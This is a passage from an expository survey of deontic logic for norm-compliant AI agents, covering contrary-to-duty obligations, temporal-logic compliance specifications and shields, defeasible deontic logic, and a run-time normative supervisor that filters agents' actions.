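In words, p is obligatory if failing to bring it about necessarily brings a violation. Anderson also assumed that violations are avoidable, so □V is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, Anderson's papers date from 1956 and 1958, while a similar proposal by Stig Kanger circulated as a typescript in 1950. Kanger's constant stands for the opposite, that all normative demands are met.

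The reduction clearly shows how a norm relates to its violation, but it also restores the laws of standard deontic logic, and with them Chisholm's contradiction. Sentence 1 means that not going leads to a violation, and sentence 2 means that going without telling does too. Together they imply that not telling leads to a violation whether he goes or not. Sentences 3 and 4, in the translation that led to the contradiction, imply that telling also leads to a violation. Every option therefore leads to a violation, which contradicts the assumption that violations are avoidable.

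We could instead write sentence 3 as □((¬go ∧ tell) → V), so that telling without going is a violation. But then Prior's problem returns, and sentence 3 follows from sentence 1. With only one constant, the second offence adds nothing to the first. Giving each norm its own constant solves this problem. Staying at home then triggers V₁, and announcing the visit but staying at home also triggers V₃. The restraining bolts of Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan similarly use a separate penalty for each norm.

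### Violations and exceptions

Prakken and Sergot add a third regulation to the cottage example, permitting a fence if the cottage is by the sea. The outcomes are as follows.

| Cottage | Fence | Regulations violated |
|---|---|---|
| Inland | none | none |
| Inland | white | the ban on fences |
| Inland | black | the ban on fences and the rule about white |
| By the sea | any colour | none |

The rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation. An inland owner with a white fence obeys this rule but still violates the ban on fences, and owes any fine for that violation. The rule about the sea is an exception that lifts the ban, so a seaside owner with a fence has done nothing wrong. Similarly, a courier who opens a parcel for a customs officer owes the firm no apology, but one who damages a parcel has still violated a rule, even after reporting the damage as required.

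Some authors had tried to keep contrary-to-duty norms consistent by letting the secondary obligation defeat the primary one. Prakken and Sergot reject this because it turns every violation into an exception, so the inland owner could avoid the fine just by painting the fence white. We also don't need to weigh the two duties and choose between them, as we do when a promise conflicts with an emergency. For example, the duty to kill gently if one kills doesn't outweigh the duty not to kill.

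An exception may have to suspend more than one norm. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* applies the seaside exception to both the ban on fences and the rule that any fence must be white. Otherwise, a seaside owner would be allowed a fence but would have to paint it white.

A ranking of worlds does not distinguish the two cases. In both, the best worlds overall have no fence, but some of the best worlds in a narrower group do. That group may be the worlds with a fence or the worlds with a seaside cottage, and the ranking does not show that only the first involves a violation. Defeasible deontic logic, which many normative supervisors use, has a separate device for each case.

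### Two recent trade-offs

In a recent compromise from Vienna, Engesser and Ciabattoni make factual detachment an axiom, so O(p|q) and q always give O(p). To make this workable, they restrict obligations to simple statements, without "and" or "or", so Ross's letter puzzle cannot be written down. They also allow an action to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction.

In Chisholm's case their logic gives a duty to go and a prohibition on telling. Deontic detachment is not an axiom, so no duty to tell appears. The agent then chooses the option with the lowest total weight of violated norms. Suppose the duty to go has weight 3 and each of the other two norms has weight 1. The costs are:

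| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Go and tell | 0 |
| Go without telling | 1 |
| Stay and say nothing | 3 |
| Stay but tell them | 4 |

This is the same order as in the four-world model. Whatever positive weights the designer chooses, violating both the primary and the contrary-to-duty norm carries a larger penalty than violating the primary norm alone. The rest of the order depends on the weights. For example, if the penalty for going unannounced were 5, a man who could still go but had no time to telephone should stay at home.

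Engesser and Ciabattoni also suggest using weights for exceptions, by giving the more specific norm a higher weight. In one of their examples, a self-driving car ought to move right for an emergency vehicle, with weight 1, but must not do so if there is a cyclist on that side, with weight 2. If a cyclist is there, the car stays put and violates only the norm with weight 1. This is the right choice, but most people would say that the first norm didn't apply, whereas in the logic it is violated. To avoid this, the designer has to write the exception into the norm's condition.

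The car may also be unsure whether there is a cyclist. Moving right then risks a penalty of 2, while staying carries a penalty of 1, so the car stays. If the road was in fact clear, it should have moved. Factual detachment thus yields different obligations depending on whether it starts from the facts or from the agent's beliefs. Engesser and Ciabattoni make the two results agree by wording norms in terms of beliefs, for example "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist", and by assuming that the agent's beliefs are correct. They show how to translate the resulting problem into a form that standard optimization software can solve, but have not yet implemented or tested the translation.

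Cignarale's *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) derives obligations from the value of outcomes. An agent ought to take the action with the highest average value across the situations it cannot tell apart. The main example is a known puzzle about ten miners trapped in one of two shafts, A or B. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, and they can block one shaft against flood water. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. The averages are 5 for blocking either shaft and 9 for blocking neither, so the rescuers ought to block neither. Yet "if the miners are in A, block A" sounds like good advice. If the miners are in A, unrestricted factual detachment would turn that advice into an obligation to block A, even though the rescuers don't know where the miners are.

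Cignarale's logic also has conditional obligations, but they don't handle contrary-to-duty norms well. "The agent ought to do a, given q" is true if q holds after the action and a is the best action available. Suppose Chisholm's man can choose among all four options, with values that follow the ranking of the worlds. Staying at home and saying nothing is not the best option, so he has no duty to do it, even given that he doesn't go. He acquires the duty only when going is no longer an option. Hansson and Lewis's ranking restricted factual detachment in the same way. If two actions tie for the highest value, both are obligatory, and Cignarale leaves open how the agent should choose between them.

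## What goes wrong when obligations are written in linear temporal logic

Engineers often state requirements for a learning agent in linear temporal logic, a logic of sequences of states that Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Writing norms in it too would be convenient, because tools already exist for turning its formulas into agent behaviour. This works for many norms but fails for contrary-to-duty obligations, because of the same feature of the material conditional that Prior noticed in standard deontic logic.

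### Formulas about histories

A formula of linear temporal logic is true or false of a history, which is an infinite sequence of states. Take this day in the life of a courier:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages a parcel | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Files a report | no | no | no | yes | no |

The logic adds a few operators to "not", "and", "or" and "if … then":

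- **next p:** p is true at the next step.
- **always p:** p is true now and at every later step.
- **eventually p:** p is true now or at some later step.
- **p until q:** q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.
- **p releases q:** q is true up to and including the first step at which p is true. If p is never true, q is always true.

Judged from step 0, "eventually report" is true of this day and "always ¬damage" is false. "¬report until damage" is also true, since no report comes before the damage. But it would be a bad way to forbid false reports, because "until" requires the damage to happen at some point, so a driver who damaged nothing all day would break the rule. "Damage releases ¬report" does not have this problem.

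Formulas can nest operators. "Always (damage → eventually report)" means that whenever the driver damages a parcel, a report comes then or later. The day above satisfies this formula.

### Shields and planners

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses such formulas to build shields for learning agents, which are programs that block unsafe actions both during and after training. The formula must be a safety specification, meaning that any history that violates it does so by some definite step, after which no continuation can repair the violation. "Always ¬damage" meets this condition, but "eventually report" does not, because a driver who has not reported yet may still do so.

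To build a shield, a program first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the history step by step and records whether the requirement still holds. It combines the automaton with a rough model of the environment and treats the result as a game between the agent and the environment. It then finds the positions from which the agent can avoid a breach forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent in those positions. For example, it would make a car heading for a cliff brake while the car can still stop.

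The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action the agent has chosen. Either way, it interferes as little as possible. *Follow the STARs* (2025) likewise defines shields as overriding an action only if a violation would otherwise be certain.

Many environments are too random for a policy to satisfy a formula with certainty. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore counts a policy as safe if it satisfies the formula with at least a chosen probability, even under the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. The theory is well developed, but according to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning researchers have made little use of it so far.

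Other methods train the agent to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. They add the automaton's state to the state of the Markov decision process, which gives the agent a record of what has already happened. They then search for the policy most likely to meet the automaton's conditions for success.

### Why the second duty adds nothing

In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues studied whether these tools could also enforce norms. They define a compliance specification as a formula that is true of exactly the histories in which the agent obeys the norm. For an obligation O(p|q), the compliance specification is "always (q → p)".

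Let a be something forbidden, and let b be what the agent must do if it does a anyway. The compliance specifications are "always ¬a" for the primary obligation and "always (a → b)" for the contrary-to-duty obligation. But "always ¬a" already entails "always (a → b)":

1. Suppose "always ¬a" is true of a history.
2. Then a is false at every step.
3. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so a → b is true at every step.
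4. So "always (a → b)" is true of the history.

Requiring both formulas is therefore the same as requiring "always ¬a" alone. The proof works for any b, including "eventually report" and "never report", so a firm that orders its drivers to report damage and a firm that forbids them to report it end up with equivalent specifications.

Once the agent has done a, "always ¬a" is false of the whole history, and so is the conjunction that contains it, whatever happens next.

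Suppose a driver has a 90% chance of getting through the day without damaging a parcel if he drives carefully, and a 70% chance if he drives fast. A planner that maximizes the probability of compliance will choose careful driving. If he still damages a parcel, the probability of compliance drops to zero whether he reports it or not. Reporting then does nothing for the planner's objective, and if it takes a little time, a planner that also gives any weight to speed will choose not to report. A shield does not help, since no action can restore a broken safety specification. Lowering the required probability does not help either, because zero is below any positive threshold.

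### The pacifist merchant

The merchant has to cross one dangerous area to reach the market but can avoid the other. Under the 2022 norms, its main options compare as follows:

| Journey | Always ¬danger | Always (danger → negotiate) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | true | true | true |
| Negotiates at the crossing, avoids the other area | false | true | false |
| Negotiates in both areas | false | true | false |
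| Fights at the crossing, avoids the other area | false | false | false |
| Fights in both areas | false | false | false |

The conjunction distinguishes staying at home from everything else, but not the best journey to the market from the worst. If the merchant has to set out, every journey has zero probability of compliance, so a planner that breaks ties by profit will have the merchant fight in both areas.

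Neufeld and colleagues obtained the same formula from a program that translates norms into temporal logic. The program returned four requirements: never be in danger, never be in danger with wood, never be in danger with ore, and never be in danger with both. Together they amount to "always ¬danger", which omits the duty to negotiate.

They also tried a weaker standard. A history is weakly compliant if, for every obligation the agent violates, the agent obeys a contrary-to-duty obligation that covers the violation. The merchant meets this standard if it either stays out of danger or negotiates when it is in danger. But staying out of danger already entails "always (danger → negotiate)", so the weaker standard only requires the merchant to negotiate when it is in danger. The ban on dangerous areas no longer has any effect, and the most profitable compliant route runs through both areas, including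 the one the merchant could avoid.

The researchers worked out these routes by hand because the shielding software they wanted to use was not ready. This matters little for the conclusion, which follows from the formulas. For comparison, they ran a merchant with a normative supervisor, which checked the merchant's actions against the norms at each step. This merchant took the route they wanted.

Whether weak compliance is good enough depends on the norm. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) distinguishes contrary-to-duty obligations that compensate for a violation from those that only make the best of a bad situation. If a customer must pay within seven days or else pay later with interest, the seller may be equally content with either. But a duty to kill gently if one kills does not make gentle killing an acceptable alternative to not killing. The merchant's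 duty to negotiate is meant to be of this second kind.

### Governatori's privacy law

The logician Guido Governatori had already questioned temporal logic on other grounds. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, starts from the difference between norms and other constraints, and adds that people can sometimes make up for a violation. He illustrates this with a fictional privacy act based on Australian law:

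1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A firm without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time. It then realizes its mistake and destroys the personal information unread, which excuses having collected it. But the firm never had permission to collect the personal information, so collecting the medical information was still illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed.

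He then tried to write the act in temporal logic, translating "obligatory" as "always". Since P(p) is short for ¬O(¬p), "permitted" becomes "not always not", or "eventually". His first version became contradictory when there was a court order, because the permission clashed with the ban. It also made the duty to destroy the data depend on "always ¬personal" and "personal" both being true, which is impossible.

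In his second version he wrote the exceptions into the conditions and added an operator ⊗ for compensation. "p ⊗ q" is true if p is always true, or if p fails at some step and q is true then or later. The act became:

| Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|
| Without an order, collecting personal data is forbidden, but destroying it compensates | ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy) |
| With an order, collecting personal data is permitted | order → eventually personal |
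| If personal data is forbidden, so is medical data | always ¬personal → always ¬medical |
| If personal data is permitted, so is medical data | eventually personal → eventually medical |

The firm's history satisfies all four formulas. It collected personal data but destroyed it, which satisfies the first. The second is true by default because the firm never had an order. So is the third, because its "if" part became false when the firm collected personal data. The fourth is true because the firm collected both kinds of data. The firm therefore counts as compliant under these formulas, contrary to what the lawyers said.

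### Describing compliance from outside

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that Governatori chose the wrong translation. That someone may collect data does not mean that they eventually will. They leave out operators for obligation and permission and describe the histories instead:

| Status | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | always (order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
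| Weakly compliant | eventually (¬order ∧ personal) ∧ always ((¬order ∧ personal) → eventually destroy) ∧ always (¬order → ¬medical) |
| Violating | eventually (¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬eventually destroy))) |

Every history satisfies exactly one of these formulas. Governatori's firm collected medical data without an order, so its history is a violation, as the lawyers said.

The formulas let a firm put off destroying the data indefinitely. Alechina, Dastani and Logan returned to the example in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), where they also discuss monitoring a system while it runs. By their definition there, a finite history violates a norm only if no continuation could satisfy the norm. A firm that has not destroyed the data could still do so later, so a monitor would never report a violation. They acknowledge that a real law would set a time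 limit, and a time limit solves this problem.

Governatori anticipated this kind of reply. He concedes that his paradox shows only that one formalization fails, and that one could list the histories that break no norm and derive formulas from them. But he considers this useless, because people would first have to work out for themselves which norms apply when, and checking the system against formulas derived from its own histories would always succeed.

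The complaint about checking does not apply to the formulas of Alechina and colleagues. The formulas were derived from the act, not from a particular firm's behaviour, so any firm can fail the test. The complaint about who does the reasoning is harder to dismiss. The formula "Always (¬order → ¬medical)" is correct only because somebody worked out that a court order for personal data also permits collecting medical data, and that destroying the personal data does not permit it.

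### What a compliance specification can carry

Neufeld and colleagues clarified the dispute by separating two meanings of "representing a norm". An explicit representation would be a formula that behaves like the statement "p is obligatory given q". An implicit representation only describes the histories that comply. They prove that an explicit representation is impossible:

1. Suppose a formula represents "p is obligatory given q" and is true of exactly the histories that comply with this obligation.
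2. Its negation then represents "p is not obligatory given q", which is a permission.
3. Nobody can violate a permission, so every history complies with it and satisfies the negated formula.
4. If at least one history complies with the obligation, that history satisfies both the formula and its negation, which is a contradiction.

This proof doesn't depend on time, so it would apply to any logic with ordinary negation in which the formula for a norm has to be true of exactly the histories that comply with the norm. It doesn't apply to standard deontic logic, because O(p) can be true on a day when somebody breaks the norm.

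Implicit representation can also handle strong permissions and some conflicts between norms. A strong permission becomes part of the norm's condition. For example, a ban on opening parcels with an exception for customs officers becomes "always (open → customs_request)". If two norms conflict, someone must specify which has priority, and the other then gets an extra condition under which it does not apply. Without a priority, no history satisfies both norms, so every option open to a planner again has probability zero of satisfying them. Later sections describe methods that weigh temporal norms against each other.

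To deal with constitutive norms, Neufeld and colleagues wrote a program that uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. The program runs the prover on every combination of labels that a state might have to determine what is obligatory there. If something is obligatory but the prover cannot prove that it holds, the program marks the combination as bad. The compliance specification is then that no bad combination ever occurs.

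In an example from Neufeld, electricity must be saved when a room is empty, and having the lights off counts as saving electricity. Of the four combinations of the labels "on" and "empty", only an empty room with the lights on is bad, so the resulting formula is "always ¬(on ∧ empty)".

The number of combinations doubles with every label. The merchant game has 29 labels, so there are about 537 million combinations, although the program can skip labels that the norms do not involve. The program has to run once before training and again whenever the norms change.

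Actions are also difficult to handle because the labels describe only states. If drivers must stop at red lights, the program would mark every state with a red light as bad, even though the driver can still stop. A second step therefore describes each action by the states before and after it. In one test, the merchant had to be environmentally friendly. Picking up wood counted as deforestation, but the merchant had a strong permission to pick up wood if it carried none. With the resulting formula, the merchant took exactly one piece, as intended.

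The researchers then made cutting a tree count as deforestation too, and added that whenever the merchant may pick up wood, it may also cut a tree. This makes one permission depend on another, as in Governatori's act, and the program handled it correctly. But its formula defined cutting as being at a tree and then at wood. If the next cell already had wood in it, a merchant carrying wood could not walk there from a tree, because the walk would count as cutting.

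| Feature of the norms | Compliance specification |
|---|---|
| Strong permission | Works, as an exception in the condition |
| Conflict with a priority | Works, as an exception to the weaker norm |
| Conflict without a priority | No history complies |
| Constitutive norms | Work, but the formula no longer shows the reason for the rule |
| Norms about actions | Work if the states before and after identify the action |
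| Contrary-to-duty obligation | Keeps only the primary or only the secondary duty |

The missing reasons matter if somebody has to explain the agent's behaviour. The merchant's formula has terms for wood and cells, but not for deforestation or the environment.

### How much of Governatori's claim survives

Alechina and colleagues correctly specify norms like those in Governatori's privacy act in temporal logic, so his paradox does not show that this is impossible. The 2022 program can produce such formulas automatically for many sets of norms. Governatori's more general suspicion about obligation operators was right, and Neufeld and colleagues repeat in 2026 that no formula of the logic faithfully models an obligation. But the proof also rules out such an operator in many other logics.

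His point about who does the reasoning also still holds. The 2022 program automates the work he thought people would have to do, but it does so with a deontic logic and uses temporal logic only to record the result.

The more serious problem for a learning agent, which his example hardly touches, is that a single formula does not rank degrees of compliance. Three formulas can describe the privacy act, and a reader knows that full compliance is better than weak compliance and that both are better than a violation, but none of the formulas contains that order. An agent that receives only one of them cannot prefer a small violation to a large one. This limit applies to using a single formula as the agent's goal. Researchers can avoid it and keep the logic, for instance by writing a separate formula for the violation of each norm and attaching a penalty to it, as Neufeld and colleagues did in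 2024.

Governatori has continued to work with defeasible deontic logic. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, uses it to constrain a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is off limits, and one rule reads "not in the centre ⊗ leave the centre". The ⊗ means that the duty to leave takes effect once the facts show that the cube is in the centre. The planner then makes the nearest legal cell its new goal. In one experiment, a rule added during the run left the cube in violation. The planner corrected this by following the duty to leave, and the success rate did not fall.

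Waldner and colleagues tested a robot arm that discarded every action it predicted to be illegal. It kept the cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of 400 runs, 5.9 times as often as an arm that ignored the law. Adding a safety margin for perception errors raised the figure to 88.7%. The researchers still had to turn the logic's conclusions into constraints on movement. A ban on the centre cell may apply to the middle of the cube or to all of it, and at each time step or along the whole path. The arm's compliance rate depended heavily on which reading they chose.

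## How defeasible deontic logic derives obligations

The robot arm of Waldner and colleagues and the program that translated norms into temporal logic both use defeasible deontic logic to work out what is obligatory. Like input/output logic, it treats a norm as a rule that leads from facts to a conclusion. A conclusion is defeasible if further information can overturn it. For example, we can reasonably conclude that a bird can fly until we learn that it is a penguin. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues chose this logic for their agents in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* because it is simple and fast, and designers can easily change the norms.

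### Facts, rules and priorities

A theory in this logic has four parts:

- **Facts** describe the situation. Each is a literal, meaning a basic proposition such as "kill" or its negation "¬kill".
- **Constitutive rules** derive further facts, for instance that opening a certain file violates patient privacy.
- **Regulative rules** derive obligations. A prohibition of p is again an obligation of ¬p.
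- **The superiority relation** is a list of pairs of rules. The pair "a > b" means that rule a wins if the two conflict.

The rules and the superiority relation make up the norm base, while the facts change with the situation.

A rule consists of conditions, an arrow and a conclusion. The conditions can include obligations, so one duty can trigger another. There are three kinds of rule, which Neufeld illustrates with birds:

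| Kind of rule | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | sparrow → bird | The conclusion holds without exception |
| Defeasible | bird ⇒ fly | The conclusion holds unless a conflicting rule prevents it |
| Defeater | penguin ⇝ ¬fly | Blocks the conclusion that the bird flies, without proving that it doesn't |

A rule written with any of these arrows has no effect when its conditions do not hold. The arrows therefore differ from the material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false.

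### A proof in three steps

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, give an example with two rules for a park:

| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| no_vehicles | park, vehicle ⇒ O(¬enter) |
| emergency | park, emergency ⇒ O(enter) |

Suppose an ambulance arrives at the park on an emergency call. A proof that it must enter has the structure of an argument:

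1. **Find an applicable rule for the conclusion.** The conditions of "emergency" hold, and its conclusion is O(enter).
2. **List the counter-rules.** These are all the rules with the opposite conclusion, including defeaters. Here the only one is "no_vehicles".
3. **Rebut each counter-rule.** One way is to show that its conditions do not hold, but the ambulance is a vehicle at the park. The other is to find an applicable rule for O(enter) that is superior to it.

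The proof therefore succeeds only if the theory contains the pair "emergency > no_vehicles". If it contains neither this pair nor its reverse, the proof of O(¬enter) fails too. The driver then has no duty to enter or to stay out, so both are weakly permitted.

This procedure keeps the logic from making the same thing both obligatory and forbidden. Governatori, Olivieri and their co-authors prove this on two assumptions: the facts contain no such clash, and the superiority relation has no cycles. If both O(p) and O(¬p) were provable, each applicable rule for O(p) would have a stronger applicable rule against it, and each of those would have a stronger one against it in turn. Because a theory has finitely many rules, this chain would eventually repeat a rule, so the superiority relation would have a cycle.

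When two duties conflict and neither outranks the other, defeasible deontic logic derives neither. Someone who has promised one friend to meet Jones and another not to meet him therefore has neither duty, and breaks no obligation whether or not he meets Jones. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins defend treating both options as permitted. They argue that another norm may depend on whether an action is permitted, and that a judge cannot refuse to decide whether that norm applies.

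Waldner and colleagues deliberately use such an unresolved conflict. When a sign turns red, one rule requires the cube to be in the centre cell and another forbids it. Neither rule is superior, so being in the centre and being outside it are both permitted. Under a third rule, these two permissions together imply a duty not to move.

Duties that conflict only indirectly both remain in force. Governatori and Mullins describe a shipping company that had planned to use two ships to carry out two contracts. One ship sank, and the other could not do both jobs. The rules O(contract_1) and O(contract_2) do not have opposite conclusions, so both obligations hold and the company has to break one. The court did hold it in breach of the contract it failed to carry out. Whether conflicting duties cancel out therefore depends on how they are worded. If the second promise had been to stay at home all afternoon,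 both promises would have remained binding.

### Gentle murder

Forrester's puzzle needs three rules:

| Name | Rule | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| ban | ⇒ O(¬kill) | Regulative |
| manner | kill ⇒ O(gently) | Regulative |
| meaning | gently → kill | Constitutive |

The given fact is that Smith kills Jones. The rule "ban" has no conditions, so it is always applicable. No rule has the conclusion O(kill), so there is nothing to rebut, and O(¬kill) holds. The condition of "manner" is a fact, and no rule has the conclusion O(¬gently), so O(gently) also holds.

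Forrester derived his contradiction by inferring O(kill) from O(gently). That inference is impossible here because obligations are not closed under logical consequence. The rule "meaning" lets us infer the fact of a killing from the fact of a gentle killing, but it doesn't let us infer any obligation.

The conclusion of a rule cannot contain "and", so if a driver must report and photograph the damage, the designer writes a separate rule for each duty. The duty to report then follows from its own rule, without closure.

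Other inferences do disappear, such as those from a general ban to a specific one. The philosopher Lou Goble gave the example of a law against camping on public streets at any time, which seems to imply a ban on camping there on Thursday night. John Broome replied that someone who camps on Thursday breaks the law even if no separate Thursday ban is derived, because the law forbids camping at any time. Governatori and Mullins side with Broome. They add that if a second law permits camping on Tuesdays, closure would produce a ban on Tuesday camping that contradicts the permission.

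They suggest that lawyers may nevertheless use closure as a defeasible rule of interpretation. For Smith, such a rule would be O(¬kill) ⇒ O(¬gently), since not killing implies not killing gently. It would conflict with "manner", and without a ranking between the two rules, Smith would no longer have a duty to kill gently. The designer would have to make "manner" superior to restore that duty.

### Chisholm's four sentences

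Chisholm's second sentence, that the man ought to tell his neighbours if he goes, can become either of two rules:

| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| visit | ⇒ O(go) |
| announce, triggered by the fact | go ⇒ O(tell) |
| announce, triggered by the duty | O(go) ⇒ O(tell) |
| silence | ¬go ⇒ O(¬tell) |

When the trigger is the fact, "announce" does not apply, because he isn't going. The conclusions are O(go) and O(¬tell), the result most people want.

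If the duty to go triggers "announce", that rule is applicable even though the man stays at home, because "visit" yields O(go). "Silence" is applicable too. In standard deontic logic these two lines of reasoning led to a contradiction. Here they block each other, so the man has neither a duty to tell nor a duty not to tell unless the designer ranks the two rules.

| | Triggered by the fact | Triggered by the duty, no ranking | Triggered by the duty, silence > announce |
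|---|---|---|---|
| He goes | O(go), O(tell) | O(go), O(tell) | O(go), O(tell) |
| He does not go | O(go), O(¬tell) | O(go) | O(go), O(¬tell) |
| The facts leave it open | O(go) | O(go), O(tell) | O(go), O(tell) |

The bottom row is a reason to prefer a rule triggered by the duty to go, because a rule triggered only once the man goes would give him no guidance before he sets out. If "silence" is ranked higher, he ought to announce his visit until it is a fact that he isn't going, and after that he ought not to. Under the opposite ranking, he ought to announce a visit that he won't make, a consequence that defenders of deontic detachment accept.

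The logic therefore allows both factual and deontic detachment, and the designer chooses between them for each norm. Chisholm's sentences do not contain the ranking, so it has to come from another source.

### Permissions as defeaters

Governatori, Olivieri and their co-authors use a driving ban to show how a defeater can express a strong permission. Private cars may not drive at weekends when air pollution is high, except in an emergency:

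| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| smog | weekend, pollution ⇒ O(¬drive) |
| exception | weekend, emergency ⇝ P(drive) |

On a polluted weekend without an emergency, "exception" does not apply and driving is forbidden. In an emergency, "exception" applies as a counter-rule to "smog", and no stronger rule rebuts it, so the proof of O(¬drive) fails. O(drive) cannot be proved either, because "exception" is a defeater and can only block a conclusion, so the driver may drive but doesn't have to.

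If an ordinary rule with the conclusion O(drive) were superior to "smog", it would require everyone with an emergency to drive, rather than just permit it. Modelling a "U-turn permitted" sign at a traffic light in the same way would require drivers to make a U-turn.

Neufeld and colleagues point out that a defeater has no effect on a strict rule. A designer who might want to add exceptions later should therefore make the ban defeasible.

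The permission also has to cover exactly the same action as the ban. A defeater for "camp on Tuesday" blocks only a ban on camping on Tuesday, so someone who camps on a Tuesday still breaks the general ban on camping. To make an exception to the general ban, the designer has to write "Tuesday ⇝ P(camp)".

Defeaters allow the logic to distinguish exceptions from violations, which a ranking of worlds cannot do. In an emergency, the duty not to drive no longer holds, so the driver has done nothing wrong. Smith's duty not to kill still holds after he has killed, and he has violated it.

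### The test for a violation

Neufeld defines an obligation O(p) as violated if the theory proves O(p) but does not prove p. For example, you are in violation if the theory proves that you ought to buy milk but does not prove that you have bought any.

The merchant's pacifist norms illustrate the test:

| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| stay_out | ⇒ O(¬at_danger) |
| negotiate | at_danger, attacked ⇒ O(negotiate) |
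| counts_as | attacked, unload → negotiate |

Suppose bandits attack the merchant in a dangerous cell, where the obligations ¬at_danger and "negotiate" both hold. If the merchant fights, the theory proves neither ¬at_danger nor "negotiate", so the merchant violates both obligations. If the merchant unloads its goods, the theory uses "counts_as" to prove that it negotiates, so it violates only "stay_out". A supervisor can therefore find the lesser evil by counting violations, as a later section explains.

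Complying with a prohibition O(¬p) requires a proof of ¬p. Neufeld adds the negation of every label that is not true in the current state to the facts, which provides this proof when p is a brute fact. An institutional term such as "privacy_violated" may not be among the labels. The designer then needs a default rule, "⇒ ¬privacy_violated", which is defeated when somebody opens the protected file. Without this rule, the compliance test would report a violation even when nobody had opened the file.

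### Chains of compensation

Some versions of the logic also have Governatori's compensation operator ⊗, so that O(a ⊗ b) makes b obligatory once someone violates a. Governatori, Olivieri and their co-authors use it for a contract:

invoice ⇒ O(pay within 7 days ⊗ pay with 5% interest ⊗ pay with 10% interest)

A customer who misses the deadline, refuses to pay 5% interest and finally pays 10% has complied with this rule, though less well than one who paid on time. If the three duties were separate rules, the same customer would have violated two of them.

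So ⊗ suits late payment but not gentle murder, because a gentle killer would count as compliant. The same worry applies to another of their examples, an Australian law against offering credit without a licence, which they write as a ban followed by ⊗ and a fine of 2,000 penalty units. A lender who paid the fine would count as compliant, although the law also provides for up to two years in prison.

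Neufeld's version for learning agents omits the operator. Each rule has a single literal as its conclusion, so a contrary-to-duty obligation is a separate rule, and obeying it never cancels the original violation.

### Speed and software

Maher (2001) proved in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that computing all the conclusions of a theory takes time proportional to the theory's size. Governatori, Olivieri and their co-authors extended the result to obligations and permissions. They measure size as the number of rules plus the number of times literals occur in them.

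The algorithm shrinks the theory as it derives conclusions. Once it has established a fact, it deletes that fact from the conditions of every rule, and deletes every rule that has the opposite as a condition. A rule with no conditions left is applicable. If the algorithm can rebut all the counter-rules to an applicable rule, that rule's conclusion holds, which allows further deletions. The algorithm never restores anything it deletes, so the number of deletions cannot exceed the size of the original theory.

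SPINdle, an open-source theorem prover, carries out this reasoning. For each literal, it reports whether the theory proves or refutes it, and it logs which rules were applicable and which were defeated by other rules. A designer can therefore trace an obligation back to the norms that produced it. In the vegan Pac-Man tests of Neufeld and colleagues, the theory rarely had more than 50 rules, and SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 milliseconds at most.

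Governatori's *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (2024) offers an alternative in answer set programming, where the programmer describes a problem as rules and a general solver finds the solutions. Waldner and colleagues used this version for their robot arm, where it took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds to plan each movement.

### What the designer has to supply

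The logic is fast partly because it is propositional, so its rules cannot contain variables. "No ghost may be eaten" must be written as one rule for the blue ghost and another for the orange one. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) studies a related defeasible logic and reports that the time needed becomes exponential in the size of the theory once arbitrary rules are allowed.

The designer also has to enter the priorities by hand. The logic does not rank an emergency above a parking rule, or a specific norm above a general one, until someone adds that pair to the superiority relation. The pairs have no weights, so ten rules together cannot outweigh a rule that is superior to each of them.

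The version used with learning agents has no built-in treatment of time. It evaluates one state and one action at a time, so a past violation affects the result only if the current facts record it. Neufeld and colleagues wanted Pac-Man's norms to change after it ate a ghost, so they added "persistent facts", which stay in the theory for the rest of the game.

Chisholm's man would run into the same problem. The agent can take only one action at a time, so the theory contains ¬go while he is telephoning his neighbours. "Silence" then applies, and if it is superior to "announce", he violates it by announcing a visit he is about to make. To avoid this, the designer would have to replace ¬go with a label for having decided not to go, or for having missed the visit.

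Finally, the logic can derive the wrong obligations if the facts it is given are wrong. Waldner and colleagues estimated the cube's position from camera images. In the runs where the arm discarded illegal actions, there were 129 cases in which the logic derived a duty to leave the centre cell. In 68 of them the cube was not in the centre, so the arm had to make up for a violation that had not happened.

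## How the normative supervisor filters an agent's actions

Defeasible deontic logic can be used to derive what is obligatory in a situation, but an agent also needs a way to determine which of its available actions are permitted. In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues built a module called the normative supervisor for this purpose. It works with a trained agent and removes actions that break a norm before the agent chooses. This run-time filtering is called "online compliance checking" in the papers.

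### One decision, step by step

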